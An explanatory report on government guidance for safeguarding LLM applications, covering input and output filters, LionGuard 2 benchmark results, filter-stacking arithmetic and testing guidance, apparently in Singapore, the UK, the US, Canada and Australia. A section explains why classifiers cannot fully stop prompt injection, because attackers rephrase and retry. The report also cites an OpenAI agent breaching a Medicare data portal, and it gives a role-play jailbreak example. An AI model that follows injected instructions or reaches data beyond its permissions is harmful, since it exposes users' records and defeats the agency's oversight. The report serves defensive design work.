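# Government technical guidance on safeguards for large language models, and its effect on how they are deployed

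## What the documents are and who has to follow them

Government technical guidance on AI safeguards consists of playbooks, standards, testing guides and policies on how to make software built on a large language model (LLM) safe enough to release. An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and generates text. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system, such as a piece of software or a rule about who must give approval. Public bodies in Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia write this guidance, mostly for other parts of their own governments but sometimes for businesses. It mostly covers the finished product that an agency releases, rather than how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind train the underlying model.

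GovTech, the Government Technology Agency of Singapore, illustrates its advice to developers with a public agency about to release a chatbot on healthcare financing. The chatbot should explain the different financing schemes but not give medical advice. The example is hypothetical, but any real team would face the same decisions. Someone has to write down what the chatbot may discuss. A user who asks which scheme covers dialysis may then ask whether the dialysis can wait, so the team must decide beforehand whether the chatbot refuses, answers or gives a phone number. The team must also choose the official documents the chatbot draws on and decide who replaces them when a subsidy changes. It needs a rule for users who type in an identity number or a diagnosis, and a test with a minimum score for launch. A named official has to accept that some answers will be wrong, even though a wrong answer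 could lead someone to skip treatment they could have afforded.

### How an LLM application is put together

An LLM application is the whole product: a model together with its instructions, data sources, filters and interface. Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether a scheme covers an elderly parent. A typical application handles the question like this:

1. An input filter checks the question. It might block an abusive message or remove an identity number.
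2. A retrieval component searches the agency's documents, such as the current scheme rules, and picks out the passages closest to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The application assembles one long text for the model. It contains the system prompt, which is the agency's standing instructions ("explain financing schemes only"), then the retrieved passages, then the user's question.
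4. The model generates an answer from that text.
5. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, and can block or alter it.

GovTech uses the word "guardrail" only for this kind of filter, which is separate from the model. Its diagram of a generic application also separates the development environment, where a team can fine-tune a model by training it further on the team's own data, from the runtime environment, where people use the product. The diagram includes agents too, which are AI systems that carry out actions through other software. The healthcare chatbot needs neither fine-tuning nor agents, but it would become an agent if the agency let it file subsidy applications for users.

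The agency here is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system into use. It controls everything in the list above except the model, which it usually rents from a lab (a company that trains the most capable models) or a cloud provider. The agency sends text to the rented model over the internet and gets text back. It can switch to a different model, but it takes no part in the original training.

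### Why the model's own safety training does not settle the matter

GovTech acknowledges that labs train their models to refuse harmful requests and that the companies hosting the models often run their own filters, but it still recommends separate guardrails. The plainest reason is that what counts as harm depends on the product. A general assistant can describe the warning signs of kidney failure as an ordinary answer, but a government chatbot about subsidies that does the same is giving medical advice in the state's name that no clinician has checked. A lab cannot train a model to refuse such questions for every customer, because some customers need them answered.

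The application also brings in material that the lab never saw. If the document store still holds last year's income ceiling, a model that works as intended will repeat the wrong figure. If the agency connects patient records, the chatbot can leak them. The risk of leakage depends on which sensitive data a given application can reach, according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body that publishes AI governance frameworks for industry. A public benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule) will therefore not cover this risk.

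Place and language also matter. GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* measures how often models refuse harmful prompts that carry cultural and linguistic nuances specific to Singapore. GovTech runs those prompts in four settings: a general chatbot, a career adviser, a physics tutor and a writer of job descriptions. That design makes sense only if a model's refusals can vary between products. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which describes a framework tried out in an internal pilot, has the same starting point. It recommends that an organisation list the risks of its own applications before evaluating them. The lab or the host can also change the model or its filters, and an agency that relied on them alone would then be running a different product from the one it tested.

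The model's training still matters, because every filter misses something, and what the input filter misses reaches the model. An agency that picks a weak model will put its effort into compensating for it. But different organisations train the model and build the application, and the guidance described here is overwhelmingly for those that build the application.

### The main documents in five countries

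Singapore has two documents that are easy to confuse. GovTech says its *Responsible AI Playbook* is for developers inside government who are "eager to launch AI products but are concerned about the risks". It covers only the technical side, and GovTech refers readers to circulars from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information for governance. IMDA's Starter Kit is for developers, testers and compliance staff in any sector. According to the *Resource Library* of the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's open-source AI testing tools, IMDA took comments on a draft until 25 June 2025. More than 60 companies responded, and version 1.0 followed in January 2026.

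Britain's main document is the AI Playbook, which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, launched in February 2025. According to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), its five parts include ten principles for all civil servants, advice on building and buying AI, and case studies written by the teams that built the systems. The service promised regular updates. Britain also has a separate AI Testing Framework.

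The American documents come from two bodies with different powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary frameworks for any organisation. Its generative AI profile applies its general AI risk framework to systems that generate text and images. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues memoranda that federal agencies have to follow. The NIST profile is also read outside the United States, and IMDA names it as one of the international frameworks that the Starter Kit aligns with.

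In Canada, the Treasury Board and its secretariat set the rules for how federal departments manage themselves. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) lists their work on AI, including guidance on generative AI, guidance on automated decisions, algorithmic impact assessments and a public register of AI systems. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the binding text. In September 2026 the government launched Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal organisation that will absorb "selected functions" of the secretariat, according to the announcement quoted in Governance Matters' *Implementing AI in Government* (2026). If those functions include the AI guidance, departments will have to deal with a new body.

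Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes both a policy and a technical standard. The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) is in its second version. The *Australian Government AI technical standard* is still at version 1, but the official index page, Australian Government Architecture's *AI technical standard for Australian Government*, now lists an addendum on agents alongside it.

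| Country | Document | Issuer | Version and date | Intended reader | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Responsible AI Playbook | GovTech | No version number; under active development | Developers of government applications | Guidance |
| Singapore | Starter Kit | IMDA | 1.0, January 2026 | Developers, testers and compliance staff in any sector | Voluntary |
| UK | AI Playbook | Government Digital Service | February 2025 | Civil servants, technical and non-technical | Guidance |
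| UK | AI Testing Framework | UK government | – | Public-sector teams that test AI | Guidance |
| US | Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Any organisation that builds or uses generative AI | Voluntary |
| US | Memoranda M-25-21 (use of AI) and M-25-22 (purchasing) | OMB | April 2025, replacing memoranda of 2024 | Federal agencies | Mandatory |
| Canada | Guidance on generative AI | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | First issued September 2023 | Federal institutions | Guidance |
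| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Treasury Board | In force since April 2019, amended since | Departments that automate administrative decisions, wholly or partly | Mandatory |
| Australia | AI policy | Digital Transformation Agency | 2.0, in effect 15 December 2025 | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Mandatory |
| Australia | AI technical standard | Digital Transformation Agency | 1, July 2025; agentic addendum, June 2026 | Agency leaders, technical teams and suppliers | Strongly recommended; binds agencies that adopt it |

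Version numbers don't reliably show whether a text is current. GovTech can edit its playbook at any time without announcing a new edition, and by April 2025 OMB had already replaced both AI memoranda it issued in 2024. A team preparing a launch therefore has to check the latest text.

### Grades of legal force

The Starter Kit is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule, although it may find it awkward to explain why it ignored well-known advice if something goes wrong. GovTech describes its playbook as "applicable to" projects across the whole of government, but that wording does not by itself oblige anyone to follow the playbook, whose contents GovTech describes as resources and recommendations.

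A voluntary standard can bind an organisation that adopts it. No organisation has to adopt Australia's technical standard, for example, but any that does must satisfy its compulsory parts before claiming to meet it.

Agencies must follow mandatory policy, which comes from a body with authority over them, but such a policy may not cover every agency or system. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the Australian policy covers all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, with exceptions for the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which have a separate legal identity, are only encouraged to follow it. Canada's directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. It would cover a tool that assessed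 who qualifies for financing schemes, but probably not a chatbot that only explains them.

A government cannot enforce a playbook against a vendor, the private company that sells the model or the application, but it can put the same demands into a contract, which binds the vendor once signed. Australia's digital agency already offers optional AI clauses in its bank of pre-drafted terms, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The government also plans to make suppliers under whole-of-government arrangements disclose any plans to use AI.

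The most detailed engineering advice tends to have the least legal force. Australia's mandatory policy requires an agency to complete an impact assessment for each use case in scope before deployment. This is a structured review of whom the system could harm and how badly. The agency must also keep an internal register of those use cases and give each one an accountable owner. The first of these new duties began on 15 June 2026, and the rest take effect in December 2026. None of them specifies an output filter or a passing test score, so the team behind an Australian healthcare chatbot has to turn to the technical standard for those.

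### Is Australia's technical standard mandatory?

The standard is not mandatory as of December 2026, although someone reading it on its own could easily think it was. It consists of numbered statements, each with criteria marked "required" or "recommended". Several fit the healthcare chatbot closely. Under the required criteria, the agency must identify situations in which the system should give no output, which would include requests for medical advice, and must show users that they are dealing with an AI system. Explaining individual outputs to users is only recommended.

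The Digital Transformation Agency defines "required" criteria as those that agencies must satisfy "to meet the standard", which makes them a condition for claiming conformity. It assigns accountability to "agencies that adopt the standard", so that sentence does not cover agencies that have not adopted it. The current web edition keeps the same wording. At the launch on 31 July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) used even milder language, writing that agencies "are encouraged to begin applying" the standard.

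The second version of the AI policy was the obvious chance to change this, because it is mandatory, took effect less than five months after the technical standard came out, and mentions the standard by name. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, the relevant chapter of the policy, says agencies "must" set up an approach to responsible AI, including a process for handling incidents, and "must" train all staff. But it describes use of the standard only as "strongly recommended", and the weaker wording is probably deliberate.

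The status of the addendum on agents is less clear. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026 to cover systems that plan and act with little supervision. It calls the addendum "best practice guidance" but also writes that agencies exploring, developing or using agentic AI "are expected to apply" it together with the standard. The introduction goes further and says agencies "must follow the requirements below", though what follows is a list of related legislation, policies and standards to consider. "Expected" is stronger than "recommended", and an agency that built an agent without consulting the addendum would need to justify that. However, the policy is still the instrument that binds agencies, and an addendum to a recommended standard is a poor way to create a new obligation.

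The Digital Transformation Agency says the standard's required criteria derive from Australian legislation, regulation, policy and ethics principles. An agency that declines the standard must therefore still meet any criterion that restates an existing legal duty, such as one under privacy law. It does not have to meet the criteria that have no separate legal basis, and it has no obligation to meet all the required criteria together. An agency that adopts the standard remains accountable for meeting it even when it buys the chatbot from a vendor or has a contractor build it.

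### Digital agencies and AI security institutes

GovTech, the Government Digital Service and the Digital Transformation Agency are digital agencies, whose job is to help the rest of government build and buy technology that works. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* describes a platform that GovTech offers other public bodies in addition to the playbook, with one tool for safety testing and another that supplies guardrails. When a digital agency deals with AI safety, it is usually concerned with whether a particular service is ready for the public.

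AI security institutes, which some countries call AI safety institutes, test the labs' models themselves, often for abilities a benefits chatbot would not need, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known. Australia's institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, separate from the Digital Transformation Agency. Its remit, according to the department's *Keep Australians safe*, is to "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". It reports its findings to ministers, agencies and regulators, but does not approve applications for release.

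The boundary is not strict. GovTech uses its benchmark to score the labs' models, though it does so to learn how they behave inside applications. NIST wrote the generative AI profile that application builders use, and it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of these institutes.

An incident in 2026 showed why a country might want both kinds of body. In June an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was not an application that an Australian agency had built or released, so an agency could have met every criterion in the technical standard for its own chatbots without gaining any control over it. The government's answer,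 announced on 10 November, was a planned regulator with power to penalise AI companies, with the safety institute carrying out independent assessments of their models. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties that the companies would have:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- flag and reduce major risks linked to their models
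- inform the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology

Ministers also call these "standards", which makes them easy to confuse with the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for agencies. They would be part of legislation that is still pending and would apply to AI companies. They would not change the status of the technical standard, which is set by the AI policy.

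## Filters on what enters and leaves the model

Suppose a user asks the healthcare financing chatbot which scheme covers a parent's dialysis, includes the parent's identity number, and asks whether the parent could safely skip a session. In GovTech's design, the input filter checks the message first.

That filter is usually a set of separate checks. One looks for personal data and can remove the identity number, so that the company hosting the model never receives it. Others score the message for abuse, for attempts to take control of the model and for straying from the chatbot's subject. This message is hard to score for subject, because half of it is about financing and half is medical. If the check gives the whole text one score, the application has to either let both halves through or turn away someone with a legitimate question.

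If the message passes, the model drafts an answer and the output filter checks it. The filter might find an insult, a subsidy figure that is not in the scheme rules, or advice about dialysis. The application can withhold such an answer, correct it, or replace it with a fixed message that gives a clinic's phone number. If the filter finds no problem, the application sends the answer to the user.

A filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden words, but GovTech warns that such lists may not always work. A list with "suicide" on it would block a question about whether a scheme pays for counselling after a suicide attempt, and it would miss a threat that used none of the listed words. Newer filters are usually classifiers, machine learning models that score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as hate speech.

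### The seven risks

GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* lists seven risks that a team might want filters for, but marks three of the entries "under development".

| Risk | What the filter looks for | Method GovTech gives | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Harmful, offensive or inappropriate content | Moderation classifiers, including GovTech's own LionGuard | Complete |
| Prompt injection | Attempts to override or get around the application's instructions | PromptGuard, a small classifier with 86 million parameters | Complete, but "an evolving area" |
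| Personal data | Names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details | GovTech's Cloak, the open-source tool Presidio, or hand-written text patterns | Complete |
| Off-topic requests | Content unrelated to the application's purpose | A classifier that compares the message with the system prompt, or a cloud vendor's topic filter | Complete |
| System-prompt leakage | Answers that reveal the standing instructions | Word overlap or similarity of meaning between the answer and the system prompt | Under development |
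| Hallucination | Statements that are false or that the sources do not support | Comparison with the source text, citation checks, or checks against a structured store of facts | Under development |
| Irrelevance | Answers that do not address the user's question | Criteria for a relevant answer, but no method | Under development |

The three unfinished entries all concern what the model writes. This gap matters because a subsidy chatbot is more likely to give a wrong income ceiling than to swear at someone. Wrong figures are also harder to filter, because a classifier can recognise an insult from the text alone but needs the current scheme rules to check an income ceiling. If the stored rules are out of date, a filter that checks answers against them can still approve a wrong figure.

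GovTech partly makes up for this in *Generative AI*, a template of security controls for government systems. There it asks agencies to set targets for accuracy and answer quality, test against them, and add measures or guardrails where the application falls short, but the template doesn't supply a filter.

GovTech trained its own off-topic filter, a classifier that reads the system prompt together with the user's message, so a new application can use it without any training data of its own. GovTech had found that asking a general-purpose model whether each message fits the system prompt flags many valid questions, and the topic filters that Amazon and Microsoft sell require the agency to define what is off-topic or provide its own examples. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes how the team first defined the problem, then had LLMs generate a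 large and varied set of examples, and trained the classifier on those. The classifier produced fewer false alarms. The team acknowledges that invented examples may not resemble what real people type, especially in several languages, and that the idea of "off-topic" stops being useful when a system prompt is very open-ended.

Later work supports the general approach. *Fence* (2026) describes small filters for particular applications, again trained on synthetic examples. A program classifies examples as synthetic or real, and the results help improve the instructions for generating the next batch. The filters performed better than simple prompts to a large model. Unlike GovTech's classifier, they need some real examples to start from and a definition of the topic for each application.

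None of GovTech's ready-made filters clearly stops the healthcare chatbot from giving medical advice. LionGuard has no category for medical advice. In its table of risks, GovTech suggests off-topic filters for both questions and answers, but it offers its own off-topic filter only for questions. A user who asks an on-topic question about dialysis subsidies could therefore get an answer that includes treatment advice. The agency would have to build or buy a separate output filter to block such advice.

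### Three principles and a score

GovTech's first principle is that filters should be "performant, localised, and fast". A stricter filter misses fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones, so the team has to choose a balance. Localisation means fitting the filter to the local language and the organisation's vocabulary, since an acronym common in one industry may mean nothing in another. Speed matters because every check adds to the time a user waits.

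GovTech also wants filters to be independent of the model. A team can then test each part separately and replace the model without rebuilding the filters.

The third principle is that filters should be actionable and configurable, which in practice means that they should return a score rather than a yes or no. GovTech gives an example with a scale from 0 to 1:

- from 0 to 0.33, the application logs the content
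- from 0.34 to 0.66, it warns the user
- from 0.67 to 1, it blocks the content

These bands are only an illustration. A team that copied them would keep a log of almost everything people wrote about their health and money, because nearly every harmless message falls in the lowest band. The effect of the bands also depends on what the score measures. GovTech distinguishes confidence, which is how certain the filter is that a text is harmful, from severity, which is how bad the harm would be. A filter might be 90% sure that one message is mildly rude and 40% sure that another describes a suicide attempt. If the bands were based on confidence, the application would block the rude message and send a warning to the person in danger, who needs a helpline.

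A confidence score must also be calibrated before it can be used this way, so that half of the messages with a score of 0.5, for example, are harmful. GovTech notes that most machine learning models are not calibrated without further work. Moving the cut-off changes the balance between recall, the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. GovTech suggests favouring recall in healthcare and precision in customer service, but the financing chatbot arguably belongs to both categories.

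### What a 95% accurate filter guarantees

GovTech argues that a separate filter sets a minimum level of safety for the whole application. It reasons that if a filter is 95% accurate at detecting language that is not suitable for work, "the entire system's safety level is also at least 95%", and the model handles the rest.

If "accuracy" means the share of messages a filter classifies correctly, a filter can be 99% accurate without catching any harmful messages. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is still correct about the other 9,900.

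If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter with 95% recall that also flags 5% of harmless messages catches 95 harmful messages and wrongly blocks 495 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 blocked messages are harmful, so its precision is about 16%. The filter is useful, but its accuracy is (95 + 9,405) ÷ 10,000, or 95%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of having no filter.

GovTech's claim holds if "accuracy" means recall. At most 5 of the 100 harmful messages then get past the filter, whichever model is used, and the model may refuse some of those. GovTech probably does mean recall, since the same chapter recommends precision and recall as measures. But the guarantee covers only the kind of harm that the filter looks for, so a filter for offensive language won't catch a wrong income ceiling. It also holds only as long as real messages resemble those in the test.

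If accuracy has its ordinary sense, the claim is still true but not reassuring. When a filter is wrong about at most 5% of all messages, the harmful messages it misses make up at most 5% of all traffic. In this example that limit is 500 messages, so the filter could miss all 100 harmful ones.

The precision is low mainly because harmful messages are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same filter would catch 950 and wrongly block 450, which is a precision of 68%. Filter developers often report a score called F1, which combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum) and so also depends on how common harmful messages are. On a test set that is half harmful, this filter has an F1 of 95%. On the traffic with 1% harmful messages, its F1 is 28%. An agency therefore can't use a published F1 to predict how many of its own users the filter will wrongly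 block. For that, it needs the false alarm rate and an estimate of how often people send harmful messages.

### Does it help to stack filters?

GovTech recommends layering several filters and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The layers add less protection when the filters miss the same inputs or outputs.

Two filters for the same harm might each catch 80% of harmful messages. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given harmful message is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so together they catch 96%. If they miss the same messages, together they still catch only 80%.

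False alarms also accumulate. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the pair flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is about 965 of the 9,900 harmless messages, compared with 495 for one filter. Five such filters would flag almost 23%. This is why GovTech advises favouring precision over recall in each filter and letting the stack raise recall. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% would block only about 197 harmless messages, so the advice is sound provided that the filters miss different harmful messages.

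*LionGuard* (2024), the paper on the first version of GovTech's toxicity filter, offers a little evidence on that point. It gives results from several filters on six texts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. LionGuard caught three texts that every other filter tried on them had missed, and missed three that at least one other filter caught, so a local filter and a general one can complement each other. However, OpenAI's Moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard agreed on all four texts that both of them assessed, catching the same two and missing the same two. Six chosen examples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a second filter of the same general kind may add much less than the 96% figure implies. A team can find out by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting those that both miss.

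The calculation also applies only to filters for the same harm. An application with separate filters for toxicity, prompt injection and off-topic requests covers more risks, but only one filter is designed to catch insults, and any of the three can wrongly block a harmless message.

### LionGuard 2

The second version of LionGuard is the best documented of GovTech's filters. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence and use slang that general filters do not recognise.

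The filter uses an existing OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A much smaller network, which GovTech trained, turns the embedding into scores. This network has 0.85 million parameters, takes up 3.2 megabytes and trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. One output classifies the text as safe or unsafe overall, and the others cover six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of these categories have two levels of severity. Hate speech, for example, ranks above a discriminatory remark. The network estimates the probability that a text reaches each level and never rates the more severe level as more likely than the milder one.

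The training set contains 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 forum comments that an LLM rewrote as chatbot queries, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The team compared six LLMs with six human annotators, used the three LLMs that agreed best with the humans to label the texts, and dropped texts on which those three did not reach consensus.

The classifier's performance depended mostly on local data. Its average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English data, and 81.5% when trained on both. When the team added machine translations of the Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, results on Tamil got worse, perhaps because the translating model toned down or mistranslated the abuse. The final training set has no separate Chinese, Malay or Tamil texts, only the words that Singlish speakers mix in, so the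 classifier's ability in those languages comes largely from the embedding model.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six other filters. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, on RabakBench, a set of test texts for Singapore:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 70.7 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
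| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 7.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 21.1 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 55.2 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.6 | 65.2 | 54.6 | 73.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of LionGuard 2's scores is for Chinese and which is for Malay. The table above uses the version that matches the figures the journalist Thian reported at the launch, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*.

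On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 leads by about 18 points in Singlish, 14 in Chinese and 9 in Malay. Some of that lead reflects the choice of test. The same four people wrote the papers on LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and both use GovTech's definitions of harm, which the researchers had to map onto the other filters' categories. A filter that separates rude from hateful text differently loses points. The comparison also dates from 2025, and vendors may have improved their products since. On general English texts, LionGuard 2 has no consistent advantage. It caught every prompt in one set of only unsafe prompts, but scored 70.5% on OpenAI's own moderation test, below all six outside filters.

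Native speakers wrote a harder test of 391 cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests with alarming words in them. LionGuard 2 again came first in Chinese and Malay, with F1 scores of 85.0% and 81.4%. In Tamil it classified only 40.7% of cases correctly, whereas flagging every case as unsafe would have been correct 66.7% of the time. Azure's filter scored slightly higher across the three languages combined. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in Tamil and found it in every embedding model they tried. An agency with many Tamil-speaking users should consider an additional filter. Google's product and LlamaGuard 4 are plausible candidates based on their scores, though the scores do not show whether they catch the messages that LionGuard 2 misses.

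The category scores are much less reliable than the overall verdict. They mostly fall between 30% and 70% across all the filters, and LionGuard 2 scores 40.0% for violence on RabakBench. This limits GovTech's principle of differentiated action, because an application can hardly reply differently to self-harm and violence if the filter often gets the category wrong. Tan and colleagues recommend human oversight in high-stakes settings.

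LionGuard 2 is separate from the chatbot's model, but it depends on an embedding model from OpenAI. If OpenAI changes that model, GovTech may have to retrain and retest the filter. Embedding also takes up most of the processing time. At the reported speed of roughly 250 to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a 100-word answer would take about half a second to check. GovTech's *LionGuard* now includes a version 2.1 that uses Google's embeddings and a "lite" version with an open embedding model, which an agency can run on its own machines without sending the text to anyone else.

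### How agencies get the filters

Most agencies don't need to install filters themselves, because GovTech runs Sentinel, a service that applies filters to the text an application sends it. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* describes Sentinel as a shared cloud service with a library of filters, some from GovTech and some from other organisations.

A developer sends Sentinel a text and a list of filters to run on it, and gets back a set of scores. In the sample response in GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), LionGuard gives 0 in every category, PromptGuard gives 0.98 for a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's constraints), and the off-topic filter gives 0.29. On GovTech's illustrative scale, the application would block this text because of the PromptGuard score, even though the other scores are low. The application does the blocking, so its developers have to decide how to combine the scores.

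Public documents differ on how mature the service is. In December 2024 GovTech described it as a closed beta, unsuitable for production systems, and expected a production version in 2025. GovTech's *Sentinel*, a product page last updated in May 2025, still calls it a proof of concept. By November 2025 GovTech was telling agencies to apply Sentinel before going live. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that in April 2026 agencies could get approved commercial models with Sentinel's filters built in, through a government platform called PlatformAI. The later accounts are probably more accurate, which would make the playbook out of date on GovTech's own product. Its Sentinel page lists LionGuard, PromptGuard and the off-topic filter as available, and the filter for system-prompt leakage, direct integration of Cloak and a benchmarking report as "coming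 soon".

Built-in filters matter because a team gets them without making any decisions, even if it never reads a playbook. They can also lead a team to assume that someone else has dealt with safety. Sentinel's filters are not tailored to a subject such as dialysis subsidies until the team supplies a system prompt and chooses its cut-offs. The team can find out whether those choices work only by testing the finished application, for which GovTech offers a service called Litmus.

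The playbook is guidance, but the government's current security controls limit agencies' freedom to skip safeguards. Under these controls, each agency should identify the safety risks of its application, set standards, test against them, and put in place "measures or guardrails" that meet them. For prompt injection, the controls call for using a product's own detection first and adding filters from Amazon, Microsoft or GovTech if that detection is missing or insufficient. An agency that wants to depart from the controls must submit its proposal to the government's AI Development Group. The controls also require any outside filtering or embedding service that processes restricted or more sensitive data to be legally bound not to keep the data for more than 24 hours or train models on it.

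### Why filters cannot stop prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. It can come from the user, or from a document or web page that the application retrieves. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that no product can fully prevent prompt injection.

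David C bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an old and well-understood weakness in which text typed into a web form can run as a database command. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the agency's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking some of the text as data or training the model to give priority to instructions, but these techniques do not create a firm boundary. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad content, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product whose maker claims that it can "stop" prompt injection.

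The same recall also gives less protection against an attacker than against ordinary users. Someone who swears at a chatbot is not usually looking for words the filter will miss, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer.

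GovTech concedes much of this. It says that classifiers such as PromptGuard learn from known attack patterns and may fail against new ones, but it still recommends having one to catch common attempts. That seems right, provided nobody treats the filter as the main defence. It can stop those attempts with little overhead, and operators may see from its log that someone is testing the system. David C also recommends monitoring, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

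The stronger response is to limit what can reach the model and what it can do. GovTech advises developers to use structured inputs instead of free text where they can. The financing chatbot could offer menus for age group and type of treatment, which would leave an attacker nowhere to write instructions, although a user with an unusual situation would have no way to explain it. Where free text is unavoidable, GovTech suggests checking that it is the expected kind, such as a résumé in a box meant for résumés. David C's argument also applies to any LLM that performs this check, because it has to read the same untrusted text.

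GovTech's cybersecurity playbook for LLM applications organizes its security controls by component. The components come from GovTech's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application* and include training data, the running model, the document store, and retrieval and agents. In this architecture, the retrieval component draws only on approved internet and government network sources. This restriction greatly reduces the number of people whose text can reach the model, though it doesn't help if an attacker can edit a page on an approved site.

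Limiting a model's privileges reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it, and to constrain what those tools do with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. He quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An attacker can steal little from a chatbot that can read only published scheme rules. If the agency connects patient records, the software that controls them should release only those the user is entitled to see, whatever the model requests. These limits matter even more for agents, which can change records as well as read them.

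Singapore's current controls combine both approaches. One of them requires safeguards that "ensure" that content from the live web "cannot be interpreted or executed as instructions", which is too strong a requirement. The recommended measures are to clean and filter the content, mark it clearly as data, and tell the model to treat it only as reference material. If David C is right, these measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, so an application that passes live web pages to an LLM cannot meet the control as written. An agency could keep the model away from the live web, or openly accept the remaining risk and give the model no access to anything important. David C adds that an LLM may not be suitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk.

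## How Singapore tells developers to test an application

IMDA wrote the Starter Kit for teams that have finished building an application but have not released it. The healthcare financing chatbot is now at this stage, with its documents, system prompt and filters in place. The team first chooses the risks that matter and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the finished application, whatever the lab found when it tested the model, and analyses the results to decide whether the application is ready.

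The kit covers five risks, which could show up in the chatbot like this:

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Answers that are wrong about general facts or about a source document | The chatbot quotes an income ceiling that is not in the scheme rules |
| Bias in decision making | Recommendations or decisions that are systematically unfair to some groups | It points women to a smaller subsidy than men in the same position |
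| Undesirable content | Content that is socially harmful, illegal or against the application's own policies | It says that a dialysis session can wait |
| Data leakage | Disclosure of sensitive information | It repeats another patient's diagnosis |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Weakness against attacks that try to override the safeguards | A user gets medical advice by telling it to play a doctor |

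Version 1.0 added bias in decision making. The May 2025 draft had only the other four, which Roy Choudhury (2025) listed in *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation*.

### Choosing what to test

Few teams can test everything thoroughly, so IMDA suggests starting from how people will use the application. The team lists the common uses, checks which of the five risks apply to each, and judges whether a bad answer could harm someone or get the organisation into legal trouble. Failures are more likely if users can type free text, or if the model has been fine-tuned, which can weaken its original safeguards. Failures do more damage when users are vulnerable or the application connects to other systems.

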